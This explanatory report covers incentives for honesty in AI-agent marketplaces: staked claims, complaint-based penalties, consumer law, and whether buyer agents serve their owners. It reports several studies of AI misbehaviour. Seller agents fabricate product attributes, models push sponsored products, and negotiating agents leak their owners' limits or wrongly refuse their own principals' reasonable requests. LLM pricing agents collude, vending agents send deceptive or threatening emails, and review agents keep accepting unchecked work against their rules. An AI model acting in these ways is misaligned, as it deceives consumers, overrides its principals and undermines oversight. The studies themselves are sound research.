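In TruthMarketTwin, a high-quality item costs $4 to make and sells for $8, while a low-quality one costs $2 and sells for $3 if the seller describes it honestly. A seller therefore earns $4 on an honest high-quality sale, $1 on an honest low-quality sale and $6 by selling a low-quality item as a high-quality one. The stake on a claim of high quality is $8. If *p* is the chance that a buyer successfully challenges a staked lie, the lie earns an average of

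$6 − $8*p*,

which is less than the honest $4 when *p* is above 1/4. The paper's appendix reaches the same threshold.

Buyers learn the true quality after the purchase and can pay $1 to challenge a staked claim. A cheated buyer ends up $3 better off than before the purchase by challenging, but $4 worse off by not challenging. An honest sale leaves the buyer $4 better off. If buyers weren't sure of the quality, a challenge would still be worthwhile whenever the chance that the claim was false exceeded one in eight.

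A seller who stakes money on a claim can expect to lose by lying when the stake, multiplied by the chance of losing it, exceeds the extra profit from the lie. In the car example, the extra profit is £3,500. If the only evidence is a records search that finds three-quarters of damaged cars, the stake has to be more than about £4,667. An honest private seller may not have that much money to lock away while the buyer checks.

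Claims about credence attributes need far larger stakes. If a seller gains £5 by falsely calling a shirt ethically made and has a 1% chance of being caught, the seller would have to stake more than £500 on each shirt for the lie to lose money on average.

The one-in-four threshold applies only to lies that a seller has staked money on. A liar who stakes nothing keeps the full $6 if somebody buys the item. Buyers can prevent this by rejecting any claim of high quality that has no stake behind it. A missing stake would then count heavily against a seller, as a missing certificate does when certificates are free.

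### What happened in TruthMarketTwin

Lei and colleagues compared the ratings-only market with one that also let sellers stake money on their claims. The table shows averages over five runs of each.

| | Ratings only | Ratings and stakes |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality items sold honestly | 216.0 | 364.6 |
| Low-quality items sold honestly | 95.2 | 83.0 |
| Low-quality items sold as high quality | 45.8 | 14.0 |
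| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total benefit | $776 | $1,485 |

False sales fell by more than two-thirds, and both sides earned more. But the remaining lies apparently went unpunished. Adding up the profit on each kind of sale gives

364.6 × $4 + 83.0 × $1 + 14.0 × $6 = $1,625.40,

which is exactly the reported profit, with nothing taken off for lost stakes. The buyers' benefit also adds up exactly without any compensation. Either the sellers had staked nothing on their 14 lies or no buyer successfully challenged them.

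The sellers' restraint is also hard to explain by profit alone. Buyers had so much money that they bought every item on sale, whatever the seller's rating and whether or not the seller had staked anything on it. A seller that only maximized profit would have lied about every item in both markets and staked nothing. GPT-4o was more honest than its incentives required, and a seller agent trained for profit might not be.

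Lei and colleagues also tested sellers under financial pressure, by posting bad news in a channel where the sellers could exchange messages:

| News posted to sellers | False sales with ratings only | False sales with ratings and stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Higher marketplace fees | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| Urgent debts | 9.6 | 1.0 |
| Rivals cutting prices | 9.8 | 8.0 |

Lei and colleagues suggest that stakes work less well in a price war because falling margins reduce the advantage of honesty. But the simulation fixed all prices, so margins never changed. Even a real price cut of $1 would reduce the profit from an honest high-quality sale and from a lie by the same amount, so the one-in-four threshold would stay the same unless the cut made honest high-quality sales unprofitable. The number of lies also varied so much between runs that the price-war result could be due to chance.

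The baseline is uncertain too. With ratings only, false sales were 45.8 in the main comparison but below 10 in all three pressure tests. Adding the message channel and bad news therefore coincided with a bigger fall than adding stakes did. Elsewhere, the paper reports an average of 131.6 false items per run in a ratings-only market. TruthMarketTwin is good evidence that stakes can reduce lying, but with five runs per condition and a single model from 2024, it is not good evidence of how much they would reduce it in a real market.

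### Stakes with human buyers

Earlier experiments used people as the buyers. *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI* (Mehta, Nichols and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 250 people and about 5,000 rounds of product sales. AI sellers deceived buyers, and staked claims limited the deception.

A working paper, *Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces* (2025), describes another experiment with 250 participants, half in a market with ratings only and half in one where sellers could also stake money. Each participant bought from seven simple bots for up to seven rounds. One bot was always honest, another always cheated, and others changed their behaviour according to a script, such as cheating only in the last round. Because the sellers were scripted, the experiment is better evidence of how buyers respond than of whether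 stakes make sellers honest.

A stake raised an item's sales by an estimated 0.31 units, about twice the estimated effect of ratings, and staked products made their first sale about three rounds sooner, even though they cost 12 instead of 10. For the extra 2, the buyer got a kind of insurance. A good product was worth 14 and a bad one 6, and the stake of 8 covered the difference, so before any challenge fee the buyer came out 2 ahead whether or not the seller had lied.

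But buyers were worse off overall than in the ratings-only market. They had the same amount to spend and paid more for each staked product, and total sales were 11.4% lower. Some buyers also challenged true claims, hoping to win the stake, and lost their fee. The paper reports that false claims fell, but the fall had not yet been tested for statistical significance.

In both this experiment and TruthMarketTwin, whoever ruled on a challenge always knew the true quality. A real marketplace would have to rule based on evidence and would sometimes rule incorrectly.

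### Penalties based on complaints

Marketplaces themselves can punish sellers, but they often don't know which claims are true. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed a penalty based only on the number of complaints.

They first measured how often AI sellers lie. Four models wrote listings for products from real brand catalogues, after seeing some of each product's true attributes and the rival listings. Under competitive pressure, even when sellers were instructed to be honest, the product's full record didn't support 63% to 80% of the attributes they added. The paper describes this as fabricating in most listings, but the figure is a share of added attributes, not of listings. When a product had few close rivals, fabrication was negligible.

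Changing the wording of the instruction rarely helped. Yang and colleagues tried several versions, including a polite request, a strict order, an ethical appeal and a checklist. Only a warning about damage to the seller's reputation made a large difference, and only for two models, reducing GPT-4.1-mini's rate to 48% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to 43%. Sellers had an incentive to lie, because AI buyers that compared an honest listing with one containing invented features chose the dishonest one at least 80% of the time.

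Yang and colleagues' penalty lowers a seller's rating, which in turn reduces its sales. Let *r* be the seller's current rating, from 0 to 1, and let *D* be the share of its customers who complain. The rating falls by

*c*(1 + *λr*) × max(0, *D* − *τ*),

where *c* sets the overall severity. The threshold *τ* is the complaint rate that the marketplace forgives. Some customers complain by mistake even when the seller has been honest, and in the main experiments about 5% did. Yang and colleagues set *τ* at 7.5%, so an honest seller with a 5% complaint rate loses nothing. If 20% of a seller's customers complain, only the 12.5 points above the threshold count.

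The term *λr* makes the penalty heavier for sellers with high ratings. With *λ* at 3.6, a seller with a perfect rating loses 4.6 times as much as one with a rating of zero for the same complaints. Yang and colleagues reason that customers scrutinise a trusted seller less, so its lies produce fewer complaints. They assumed how much less customers scrutinise it and did not measure this.

The threshold protected honest sellers, who kept all their sales under this penalty but only 91% under a strong penalty that counted every complaint. In tests with four AI models as sellers, the penalty with the threshold also gave the best combined result for buyers and honest sellers of the seven policies compared, without access to the truth about the products.

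The penalty alone barely changed what the sellers wrote. Their fabrication fell sharply only when the researchers added a note to a seller's instructions after its rating dropped. The note reminded the seller to watch its rating and sales and to reconsider what it had changed, but didn't mention honesty. When the note stayed in place for the rest of the run, it cut fabrication by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two open models and by 17 and 34 in the two commercial ones. A similar note that didn't mention reputation or sales had no such effect. A marketplace can't add instructions to a merchant's private agent, but the merchant has a reason to add them itself once lying reduces its sales.

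The penalty also leaves room for some lies. Suppose 30% of misled customers complain, along with 5% of everyone else. A seller that misleads a share *m* of its customers stays at the threshold if

0.3*m* + 0.05(1 − *m*) = 0.075,

so it can mislead 10% of them without a penalty. When Yang and colleagues told AI sellers to exploit this allowance, the sellers misjudged it and fabricated so much that their ratings collapsed. A better calculator could do it.

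If only 7.5% of misled customers complain, the seller can mislead every customer without exceeding the threshold. Complaints are likely to be this rare for a credence attribute, which buyers can't verify even after buying the product, so the penalty works best for claims that buyers can test after the sale.

Setting the threshold is also difficult. The marketplace uses the sellers with the fewest complaints to estimate the normal rate of mistaken complaints, which works best if nearly honest sellers are the largest group. If most sellers fabricate, the marketplace could treat complaints about real lies as mistaken and leave those lies unpunished. Yang and colleagues suggest basing the estimate on an even smaller group of sellers with few complaints when liars are common.

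### When buyers lie

AI makes it easy to complain. A buyer's agent could dispute every purchase in the hope of a refund, and a rival seller could file complaints from thousands of fake customers.

Ratings are particularly vulnerable to fakes because posting one is free and requires no proof. Twenty false ratings could ruin a new seller but would hardly affect a seller with 10,000 genuine ratings. If only people who have bought something can rate it, an attacker has to at least make a purchase for each false rating.

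With stakes, the challenge fee discourages false complaints as long as rulings are accurate. In TruthMarketTwin, a false challenge always loses $1. But the prize for a successful challenge is $8, so if more than one in eight challenges to honest sellers were wrongly upheld, an agent would profit from challenging every sale. At an error rate of one in eight, an honest seller challenged on every sale would lose an average of $1 per sale, a quarter of its profit. Raising the fee to $4 would make false challenges unprofitable unless more than half succeeded, but it would also deter a buyer who was only 40% sure of a lie.

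Yang and colleagues' penalty can cope with a general rise in false complaints because the marketplace can raise the threshold for everyone. In their tests, the harm a calculating liar could do grew gradually as complaints became less reliable, until the marketplace could no longer use them to tell liars from honest sellers.

A campaign against one honest seller is more dangerous because it leaves other sellers' complaint rates unchanged. If false complaints raise that seller's rate from 5% to 25%, the formula treats it as a liar. The penalty grows with the seller's rating, so the same campaign does 4.6 times as much damage to a seller with a perfect rating as to one with a rating of zero. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Lei and colleagues tested an organised campaign like this.

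A marketplace could limit the damage from false complaints by inspecting products that get a surge of complaints, and lowering a product's rating only if the inspection confirms a problem. Courts already require evidence before ordering a seller to pay, so false complaints are more likely to slow the courts down than to produce wrong judgments.

### What the law says about a seller's AI

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, says in its guidance *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that a business is responsible for what its AI agent does in the same way as for what an employee does, even if another company supplied the agent. The guidance covers misleading omissions as well as false statements, so a dealer's agent could break the law by failing to mention that a car had been in a crash. The business can be fined up to 10% of its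 worldwide turnover and may also have to compensate customers.

The CMA's *Unfair commercial practices* gives guidance on what the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 prohibits in trade between businesses and consumers. Those rules normally don't apply to someone selling their own car privately.

In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices. Under the Commission's policy, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. The Commission doesn't have to show that the business meant to deceive, which helps it when an AI agent invented the claim. Another federal law, the Lanham Act, lets competitors sue over false advertising, so a rival that loses sales to a lie has a reason to gather evidence of it.

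The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits false information and misleading omissions that are likely to change the average consumer's decision. National authorities and courts enforce it, and they can require a business to provide evidence for its factual claims. This power is especially useful for credence attributes, such as how a shirt was made, because the seller may hold the only records.

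All these rules either predate shopping agents or make no special exception for them. The CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) explains that UK consumer law applies whether people or AI make the decisions, and that what matters is the effect on consumers' choices. The law firm Reed Smith's note *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI* (2026) reports that EU regulators have also begun to explain how existing rules may apply to AI agents.

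How much the law deters a seller still depends on the chance of enforcement. A shop with a turnover of £5 million risks a fine of up to £500,000. If one lie in 1,000 led to the full fine, a lie would cost £500 on average, much less than the £3,500 a seller could gain by lying about one damaged car. A seller whose agent repeats the same lie to thousands of customers is more likely to be fined, because a regulator has more reason to act and more evidence to use.

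### Claims that only a buyer's agent reads

The law is less clear on claims addressed to a buyer's AI. The American and European tests depend on how a reasonable or average consumer would respond, but the consumer may never see the listing. A false claim that a car is "accident-free" should be an easy case, since it is false whoever reads it and the consumer bears the loss.

A hidden instruction to ignore rival offers is a harder case. It may contain no false statement, and no person would read it. A regulator could argue that it still leads the consumer to a purchase they wouldn't otherwise have made, which fits the CMA's emphasis on effects. A seller could reply that the law protects people from deception, and that no person was deceived. The CMA's guidance doesn't settle this, since its examples all concern a business's own agent dealing with customers. In its research paper, the CMA acknowledges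 that AI agents raise questions about whether the current protections are fit for purpose.

The law also can't punish the software on either side. Riedl and Desai point out that human agents face financial and even criminal penalties for misbehaving, but software agents don't. Any penalty has to fall on a person or company, such as the merchant or, in some cases, the provider of the buyer's agent.

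### Proving what the seller claimed

Before anyone can rule that a claim was false, the buyer has to show that the seller made it. The passenger in the airline chatbot case had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, and in 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay compensation. When an agent does the shopping, the buyer may never see the seller's claim. The web page can change the next day, and a seller's agent may describe the same product differently to each customer.

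de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026), in *Get In, Decide, Prove*, examined what evidence a buyer's agent would have. They gave an agent one purchase to consider at each of four large businesses, with a fixed budget and a condition about refunds or cancellation. At a hotel, the site mentioned a compulsory nightly fee for its default dates but not for the dates the customer wanted. At an airline, one page promised cancellation within 24 hours without penalty, and another said that part of the fare was not refundable. In a later dispute, the outcome could depend on which page the agent had seen.

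At all four businesses, the only record of the terms before the purchase was the agent's own. A seller can reply that such a record is mistaken or forged. Other records are harder to dismiss:

| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer agent's own log | What the agent reports having seen | Whether the seller really displayed it |
| An offer signed by the seller | That the seller committed to these terms | Whether the claims are true |
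| A copy of the page made by an independent witness | That the site displayed these terms at a certain time | Whether the claims are true |
| The payment company's record | The amount, the date and who received the money | What the seller promised |

A seller that digitally signed the words "accident-free" could not later deny making the claim, but the buyer would still need something like a mechanic's report to prove it false.

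A seller can also avoid the problem by never making a definite claim. de Valois-Franklin and colleagues used automated rules to check 330 merchants with online stores, and could determine the full price, including tax and delivery, at only 18. The true number is probably higher because the rules were too strict. An AI reviewer agreed with only 57% of the failures it checked on prices and other terms. Missing terms still seem to be common, and they can be legal. For example, a US rule requires sellers of short-term lodging and live-event tickets to show the total price, but lets them leave out government charges if they disclose them before the customer agrees to pay.

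Penalties for lying do not apply to promises the seller never made. A buyer agent can ask for the missing term in writing, decline to pay until it gets an answer, and save that answer with the listing.

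## Can the buyer's agent end up serving the seller?

A buyer's agent that finds a crash record but doesn't report it is no more useful to the buyer than one that never looked. It may leave the record out because someone profits from the omission, but an agent can also help the seller by mistake.

| How it happens | Example | Kind of problem |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's provider earns money from sellers | The provider gets a commission if the car sells, so its agent plays down the crash | Conflict of interest |
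| The agent gives away its owner's limits | It lets slip that the owner would pay £9,000 | Error |
| Both agents run on the same model | Both misread the same repair invoice | Shared error |
| The two agents deal with each other repeatedly | Each makes the other's job easier by no longer insisting on records | Collusion |

These problems need different remedies. A more capable model could help an agent read invoices, but its provider would still have a reason to favour sellers who pay, which a ban on commissions could address.

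*Collusion* means that agents with different principals cooperate against the interest of at least one of them. Taking a commission from sellers isn't collusion in itself, because a provider can do that and still give honest advice, but taking a secret payment to hide a particular crash would be. Economists also say that sellers collude when they keep prices high together, but the victims in that case are buyers, whom the sellers' agents don't represent.

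### What honesty has to pay

Jean Tirole's "Hierarchies and Bureaucracies" (1986) analyses bribery among three parties. *A note on hierarchies and bureaucracies* (2010) explains that the principal lacks the time or knowledge to watch the agent who does the work, so the principal pays a supervisor to collect information. The supervisor sometimes discovers what the agent knows and sometimes nothing. In a car sale, the consumer is the principal, the buyer agent's provider is the supervisor, and the seller is the supervised party.

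A supervisor who has found something can pretend to have found nothing, and the seller may pay for that. Let *w*_R be what the consumer pays for a report of a crash, *w*_N what the consumer pays for a report that finds nothing, and *B* the bribe. Honest reporting pays at least as well as silence if

*w*_R ≥ *w*_N + *B*.

(The 2010 note argues that Tirole's analysis contains an error, because nobody but the agent can tell apart two cases in which the supervisor finds nothing. The condition above concerns a supervisor who has found something.)

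The owner of the damaged car gains £3,500 by hiding the crash, so they could offer the provider a bribe of up to £3,500. To rule out every bribe, the consumer would have to pay the provider £3,500 more for a crash report than for a clean one. But the consumer would lose only £3,500 by buying the damaged car, so the reward would use up the whole benefit of finding the crash. The consumer could get the money back by charging the provider £700 for every clean report and paying it £2,800 for every crash report. With 20% of cars damaged, these payments cancel out on average, though few providers would accept such terms.

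Making bribes harder to pay is cheaper. If secrecy and legal risk mean the provider gains only 30p from each pound the seller spends on bribes, a reward of £1,050 is enough.

Rewards for finding crashes also encourage false alarms. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) address this in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* by adding a verifier that rewards or penalizes an AI monitor. The monitor gains a fixed reward for exposing a real deception, loses the same amount for a false accusation or a missed deception, and gets nothing for a correct all-clear. They prove that honesty is then the best strategy if the expected penalty for deceiving exceeds the gain, much like the condition for staked claims. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, their method beat the best alternative by 39.8% in tasks completed without deception. However, the monitor's rewards came only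 from the verifier, so the experiment didn't test whether a monitor would stay honest if a seller could also pay it.

### A commission on the car

A commission is legal, but it can have the same effect as a bribe. If the dealer pays 3% on an £8,500 car, the provider loses £255 when its agent reports the crash and the buyer decides not to buy. Under Tirole's condition, the buyer would have to pay the provider at least £255 more for a warning that stops the purchase than for a completed purchase.

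The provider loses much less if the buyer then buys another car through the same agent. If a second dealer pays 3% on an £8,300 car, the provider loses only £6 because of the first car's crash. Equal commissions therefore give an agent a strong reason to recommend buying something, but little reason to prefer a particular car. But commissions may not stay equal. The seller of the damaged car could offer 10%, or £850, and still keep £2,650 of the gain from hiding the crash. An unusually high commission should therefore make a buyer suspicious.

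The provider also risks losing a customer. Suppose the owner pays £20 a month for the agent and would have stayed for another three years, paying £720. Hiding the crash to earn £255 is profitable unless the owner has at least a 35% chance of finding out and leaving. That chance may be high for a car that rusts within a year, but it is close to zero for most credence attributes.

### How strongly money can steer advice

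*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu et al., 2026) tested how models handle conflicts between users and advertisers. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa et al., 2026) repeated the tests on ten open models and two older OpenAI models. In one test, a model worked for a travel site sponsored by some airlines. It could recommend a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 or a similar unsponsored one for $500 to $700.

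The open models recommended the expensive sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, ranging from 17% for Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B. When the user asked for the cheaper airline by name, the models still mentioned the sponsored one 42% of the time, and in most of those cases they didn't clearly disclose the sponsorship.

Users could defend themselves by first asking for a neutral comparison table. This cut the open models' rate of sponsored recommendations to 1.0%, and the OpenAI models' rate from 53.0% to zero. The table put the two prices side by side, which made the expensive flight hard to justify. A table would help less if the agent had left out the sponsored product's disadvantage, such as a crash.

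*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured the effect on real choices. In the study, 2,012 regular e-book readers each used either a search page or a chatbot to choose a book to keep. The researchers selected a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored", so a reader who ignored the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

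| How the system promoted sponsored books | Readers who chose one |
|---|---|
| Search page that listed them near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot with orders to persuade | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot with orders to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% |

Persuasion had a much larger effect than putting the books first. The drop from 61.2% to 55.5% with labels could be due to chance. When the chatbot hid its intent, fewer than 15% of readers noticed any bias. These results show what a provider could do by instructing a chatbot to persuade, not what any provider does. The wrong e-book also costs little, and people might resist persuasion more when buying a car.

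A provider can also steer a purchase without changing how its agent ranks products. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines an agent that asks about whichever attribute the sponsored product does best on. If the sponsored car has low mileage and a poor safety rating, the agent might ask whether the buyer cares about mileage and never mention safety. The buyer answers truthfully, and an unbiased recommender with no information about the sponsorship then picks the sponsored car. The paper demonstrates this in a simulation and doesn't estimate how much real shoppers lose.

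Providers already make money from advertisers. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI extended advertising in ChatGPT to 31 European markets in August 2026, and that the ads are most likely to appear when people ask for product recommendations. Selling these ads gives the provider a conflict of interest, although an ad beside an answer doesn't prove that the advertiser influenced the answer.

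### Giving away the buyer's limits

An agent can also fail its owner even if nobody has paid it to do so. Language models learn to help whoever they are talking to, which in a negotiation is the other side. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) tested 13 models on tasks where the agent had to represent one party while another pressed it for information or concessions.

In one example, an agent is selling a car for $15,000 on behalf of an owner who would accept as little as $12,000. When the buyer asks for the lowest acceptable price, the agent reveals it. The buyer then offers $11,500, and the agent accepts and adds that the owner seems keen to sell. A buyer's agent could make similar mistakes, such as revealing the most the buyer would pay.

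Nine models failed their principals in fewer than 20% of runs. Three failed in more than half, mostly by refusing their own principal's reasonable requests, such as summarising the principal's notes. On 24 new tasks, the first group leaked private facts in 18% of runs. The group that refused too much leaked them in only 1%, but wrongly refused requests in 82%. Extra training and instructions about loyalty could reduce either error, but only by increasing the other. An agent that never leaks may therefore be no better than a checker that rejects every claim.

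Keeping the budget secret is not enough, because an agent that shops the way its owner would reveals it. In Alavi and Nozari's headphone experiment, estimates of the most the consumer would pay were off by an average of $48 when the agent had only a description of the consumer, and by $92 when it had the exact budget and instructions to hide it. Claude Haiku 4.5 played the buyer, the seller and the estimator, so the estimates may have been unusually accurate because the estimator was reading text written by the same model.

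Alavi and Nozari argue that no instruction can stop this leak. They suggest sending requests through an intermediary that hides who is asking, changing the description from one conversation to the next, or pooling many consumers' requests. Each of these makes the agent's shopping less tailored to the buyer, which would matter very little for a standard phone charger but might matter a lot to someone who needs an unusual wheelchair.

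### Two copies of the same model

Suppose a seller agent writes a car's listing from its repair invoices and misreads a sign of crash damage 20% of the time. The buyer agent checks the listing against the same invoices and also misreads them 20% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, both miss the damage in only 4% of cases. If they run on the same model, they may tend to misread the same invoices. For two agents with the same error rate *m*, the chance that both are wrong is

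*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*),

where *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. With *m* at 20%, a correlation of 0.5 raises the chance from 4% to 12%. If the errors always coincide, it is 20%, and the buyer agent's check catches nothing.

Neither agent is disloyal here, and the merchant may believe the listing. The fault is hard to notice because the agents' agreement looks like two separate pieces of evidence.

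Using the same model on both sides doesn't always favour the seller. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, the buyers haggled with copies of themselves and came out ahead. But bargaining is a different skill from reading evidence, and those results don't show how often two copies of a model would miss the same damage. An operator could find out by giving both agents invoices from cars with known histories and counting how often both are wrong about the same car.

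### When sellers' agents keep prices high

Most research on collusion between AI agents concerns sellers. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) describes experiments in which two GPT-4 agents set prices for rival firms over 300 periods. The agents could see each other's prices but couldn't exchange messages. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't suggest that they cooperate. They consistently set prices above the competitive level, and one version of the instructions produced profits close to what a monopolist owning both firms would earn. Prices also stayed above the competitive level with GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

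Fear of a price war was part of the reason. When Fish and colleagues replaced an agent's written plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, it set substantially higher prices. A simple calculation shows why such fear can keep prices up. Suppose two dealers each make £100 a week at a high price. One could make £180 for a week by undercutting the other, but a price war would then leave both with £40 a week. If a dealer values £1 next week at *d* pounds today, keeping the price high is at least as profitable when

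100/(1 − *d*) ≥ 180 + 40*d*/(1 − *d*), so that *d* ≥ 4/7, or about 0.57.

A dealer who cares only about this week's profit will undercut. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that two patient AI agents charged about $1.80, but when one of them considered only immediate profit, the average price fell to $1.62. Buyer agents could also weaken such collusion by comparing every offer and switching quickly, which would make undercutting more profitable. If undercutting earned the dealer £250 instead of £180, *d* would have to be at least 0.71 for the collusion to last. Buyer agents that take the first offer make collusion easier to sustain.

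In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025), five AI sellers traded with five AI buyers. Each lot of metal was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer, so the competitive price was $90.

| Conditions for the sellers | Average price |
|---|---|
| No messages between sellers | $87.71 |
| Messages allowed | $90.52 |
| Messages, with a monitor watching for collusion | $86.24 |
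| Messages, with the chief executive demanding high margins | $96.26 |
| Messages, with both the monitor and the demand | $96.16 |

The price difference from messages alone could be due to chance, but the chief executive's demand had a large effect, and monitoring did nothing to offset it. Sellers didn't earn more from the higher prices, apparently because they made fewer sales. Those that could exchange messages earned a total of $451 on average, compared with $613 for those that couldn't.

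In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) studied a longer and less restricted competition. Across 20 runs, agents running on 13 models managed rival vending machines for a simulated year, with no instructions to cheat or to behave well. Of their 2,583 emails, 12.6% contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or an attempt to collude. Attempts to collude made up about a fifth of these, or 2.6% of all emails. In one, a Claude Opus 4.6 agent invited a rival running on Gemini 3 Pro to charge $3.00 for water.

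An agent's odds of sending a rival a misaligned email were 1.65 times as high if it had recently received one from that rival. But the odds that an email was misaligned fell by about 10% for every 30 days of the simulated year, so familiarity didn't make the agents' conduct steadily worse.

### Could a buyer's agent collude with a seller's?

No published experiment appears to show a buyer's agent and a seller's agent colluding against a consumer. In the experiments above, sellers cooperated with other sellers. Agrawal and colleagues used AI agents as buyers too in their auctions, but measured collusion only among the sellers.

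The closest evidence comes from agents that check each other's work. In *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026), two agents each reviewed a piece of code and then accepted or rejected the other's review. The rules allowed them to accept only after seeing a complete log of the work, but the logs were too long to send, so an agent that followed the rules had to reject every time. A reward for correct verdicts usually favoured accepting, and many pairs learned to accept despite the rules.

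Once both agents in a pair had accepted twice, Cahyono changed one condition at a time. After the agents learned that the rewards had stopped, both still accepted in 56% of rounds with GPT-6-Luna, 97% with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and 100% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Erasing both agents' memories ended the habit completely. When Cahyono replaced one agent with a new one running on a different model and continued the rewards, the pair was colluding again within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs.

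A buyer agent that orders from the same wholesaler every week could develop a similar habit. Suppose it must see a safety certificate before each order, the certificates always arrive late, and its operator scores it on completed orders. The agent might start accepting the seller agent's summary instead, and keep doing so even after the operator changes the scoring. This is speculative, because the agents in Cahyono's experiment weren't trading. Cahyono also tried two market settings, but neither produced a usable test.

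The experiment suggests two precautions. When Cahyono made it possible to send complete logs, the colluding agents started reading them again and accepted only two of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work. The operator should therefore make sure the buyer agent can get the certificates. The operator could also occasionally erase the agent's memory of past conversations, as long as it keeps a separate record of which sellers cheated.

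Reading the agents' messages is a weaker safeguard. Fish and colleagues' agents kept prices high without exchanging messages, and other researchers have studied agents that hide signals in ordinary-looking text.

### Keeping the agent on the buyer's side

The most direct remedy for a conflict of interest is for the user alone to pay the provider. This removes the £255 incentive to hide the crash, but it doesn't prevent leaked limits or shared errors, and many people will prefer a free agent. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) points out that advertising can pay for a better free service, which makes people less willing to pay for one without ads. A user who pays also needs a promise that the provider takes nothing from sellers, because a subscription doesn't rule out commissions.

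The law already requires human agents to be loyal. Riedl and Desai give the example of an agent who receives $10,000 to buy 100 widgets, finds them for $9,000 and keeps the difference, which the duty of loyalty forbids. They also imagine an AI shopping agent that finds an item at $425 but buys it at $450 because its provider has a deal with the seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty, but for a shopping agent the duty would have to bind the provider. The duty's great advantage is its breadth, because it could cover an agent that asks only the questions a sponsor likes, which a ban on paid rankings would miss. But the owner can't complain about a $425 offer that the agent never mentioned, so the provider would also have to keep a record of the offers its agent found.

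Whether an agent serves the buyer also depends on which stores let it in. Many large retailers don't let AI assistants complete a purchase, and in November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser, over its agent's shopping on Amazon. A store that can block an agent can also set conditions for access that benefit the store. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) considers a similar condition for publishers, under which agents could use their content only if they showed users the publishers' ads. The ads would pay for the content, but agents would have to deliver messages that their users don't want.

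The labels in Salvi and colleagues' experiment suggest that disclosing commissions does little for people. Disclosure may also reduce trust in honest agents, since *Monetizing Intelligence* cites an experiment in which disclosing advertising made an AI seem less neutral. It would be more useful if it included the best offer from a seller who pays no commission. The owner in Riedl and Desai's example would then see $425 next to $450. A second agent could also use the disclosed commissions to decide which recommendations to check, but it should have no stake in the sale, because an agent that earns the same commission doesn't really oppose the seller.

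Using different models for the buyer's and seller's agents should reduce shared errors, but the evidence that it prevents collusion is weak. Collusion usually returned when Cahyono brought in a different model, and Agrawal and colleagues found no clear difference in price between mixed and uniform groups of sellers. In the vending competition, Li and colleagues couldn't determine whether agents from the same provider treated each other differently, because the answer depended on which AI model classified the emails.

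Outside audits could catch biased recommendations, but they have to test what consumers actually see. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent 117 real shopping questions to ChatGPT and Gemini three times each, both through the public websites and through the APIs that software developers use. For the same question, ChatGPT's two versions shared only 12.0% of the source websites they displayed, and Gemini's shared 14.8%. Answers also changed between repetitions, so an auditor who asks once through the API could easily draw the wrong conclusion. Auditors in the European Union will have more power than most, because the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. The designation subjects ChatGPT to independent audits and to rules on researchers' access to data.

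An auditor who can see only the agent's recommendations can't tell whether it recommends a product often because the product is good or because the seller pays a commission. The provider could test this by randomly switching commissions on or off for a sample of requests. If its agent recommended a seller's products in 20% of 1,000 requests without a commission and 25% of 1,000 with one, the difference would probably not be due to chance. The auditor should also compare the agent's questions, since a sponsor may have influenced only those.

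## Does better checking lead to honesty or to more persuasion?

When buyer agents start to catch false claims, a seller might improve its product or pay for proof that the product is good. It might also switch to claims that buyer agents can't check.

### Where a seller's effort goes

Suppose a firm makes power banks, the portable batteries that recharge phones. Buyer agents score its listing on capacity, which a laboratory can measure, and on the ethical sourcing of the metals inside, which they cannot check. The firm has 100 hours a month and spends them wherever they add the most points.

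An hour spent improving the battery adds 6 points, but only if the firm spends another half hour proving the improvement, so the firm gains 6/1.5 = 4 points per hour. An hour spent inflating the capacity figures adds 10 points if buyers believe them. If buyer agents catch a share *c* of the inflated claims and give no points for them, that hour adds 10(1 − *c*) points on average. An hour spent on stories about ethical mines adds the same number of points however well buyers check capacity claims.

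| Inflated capacity claims that buyers catch | Points per hour from inflating capacity | Best use of time if ethics stories earn 3 points an hour | Best use of time if they earn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | Inflate capacity | Inflate capacity |
| 40% | 6 | Inflate capacity | Inflate capacity |
| 55% | 4.5 | Inflate capacity | Tell ethics stories |
| 80% | 2 | Improve and prove | Tell ethics stories |

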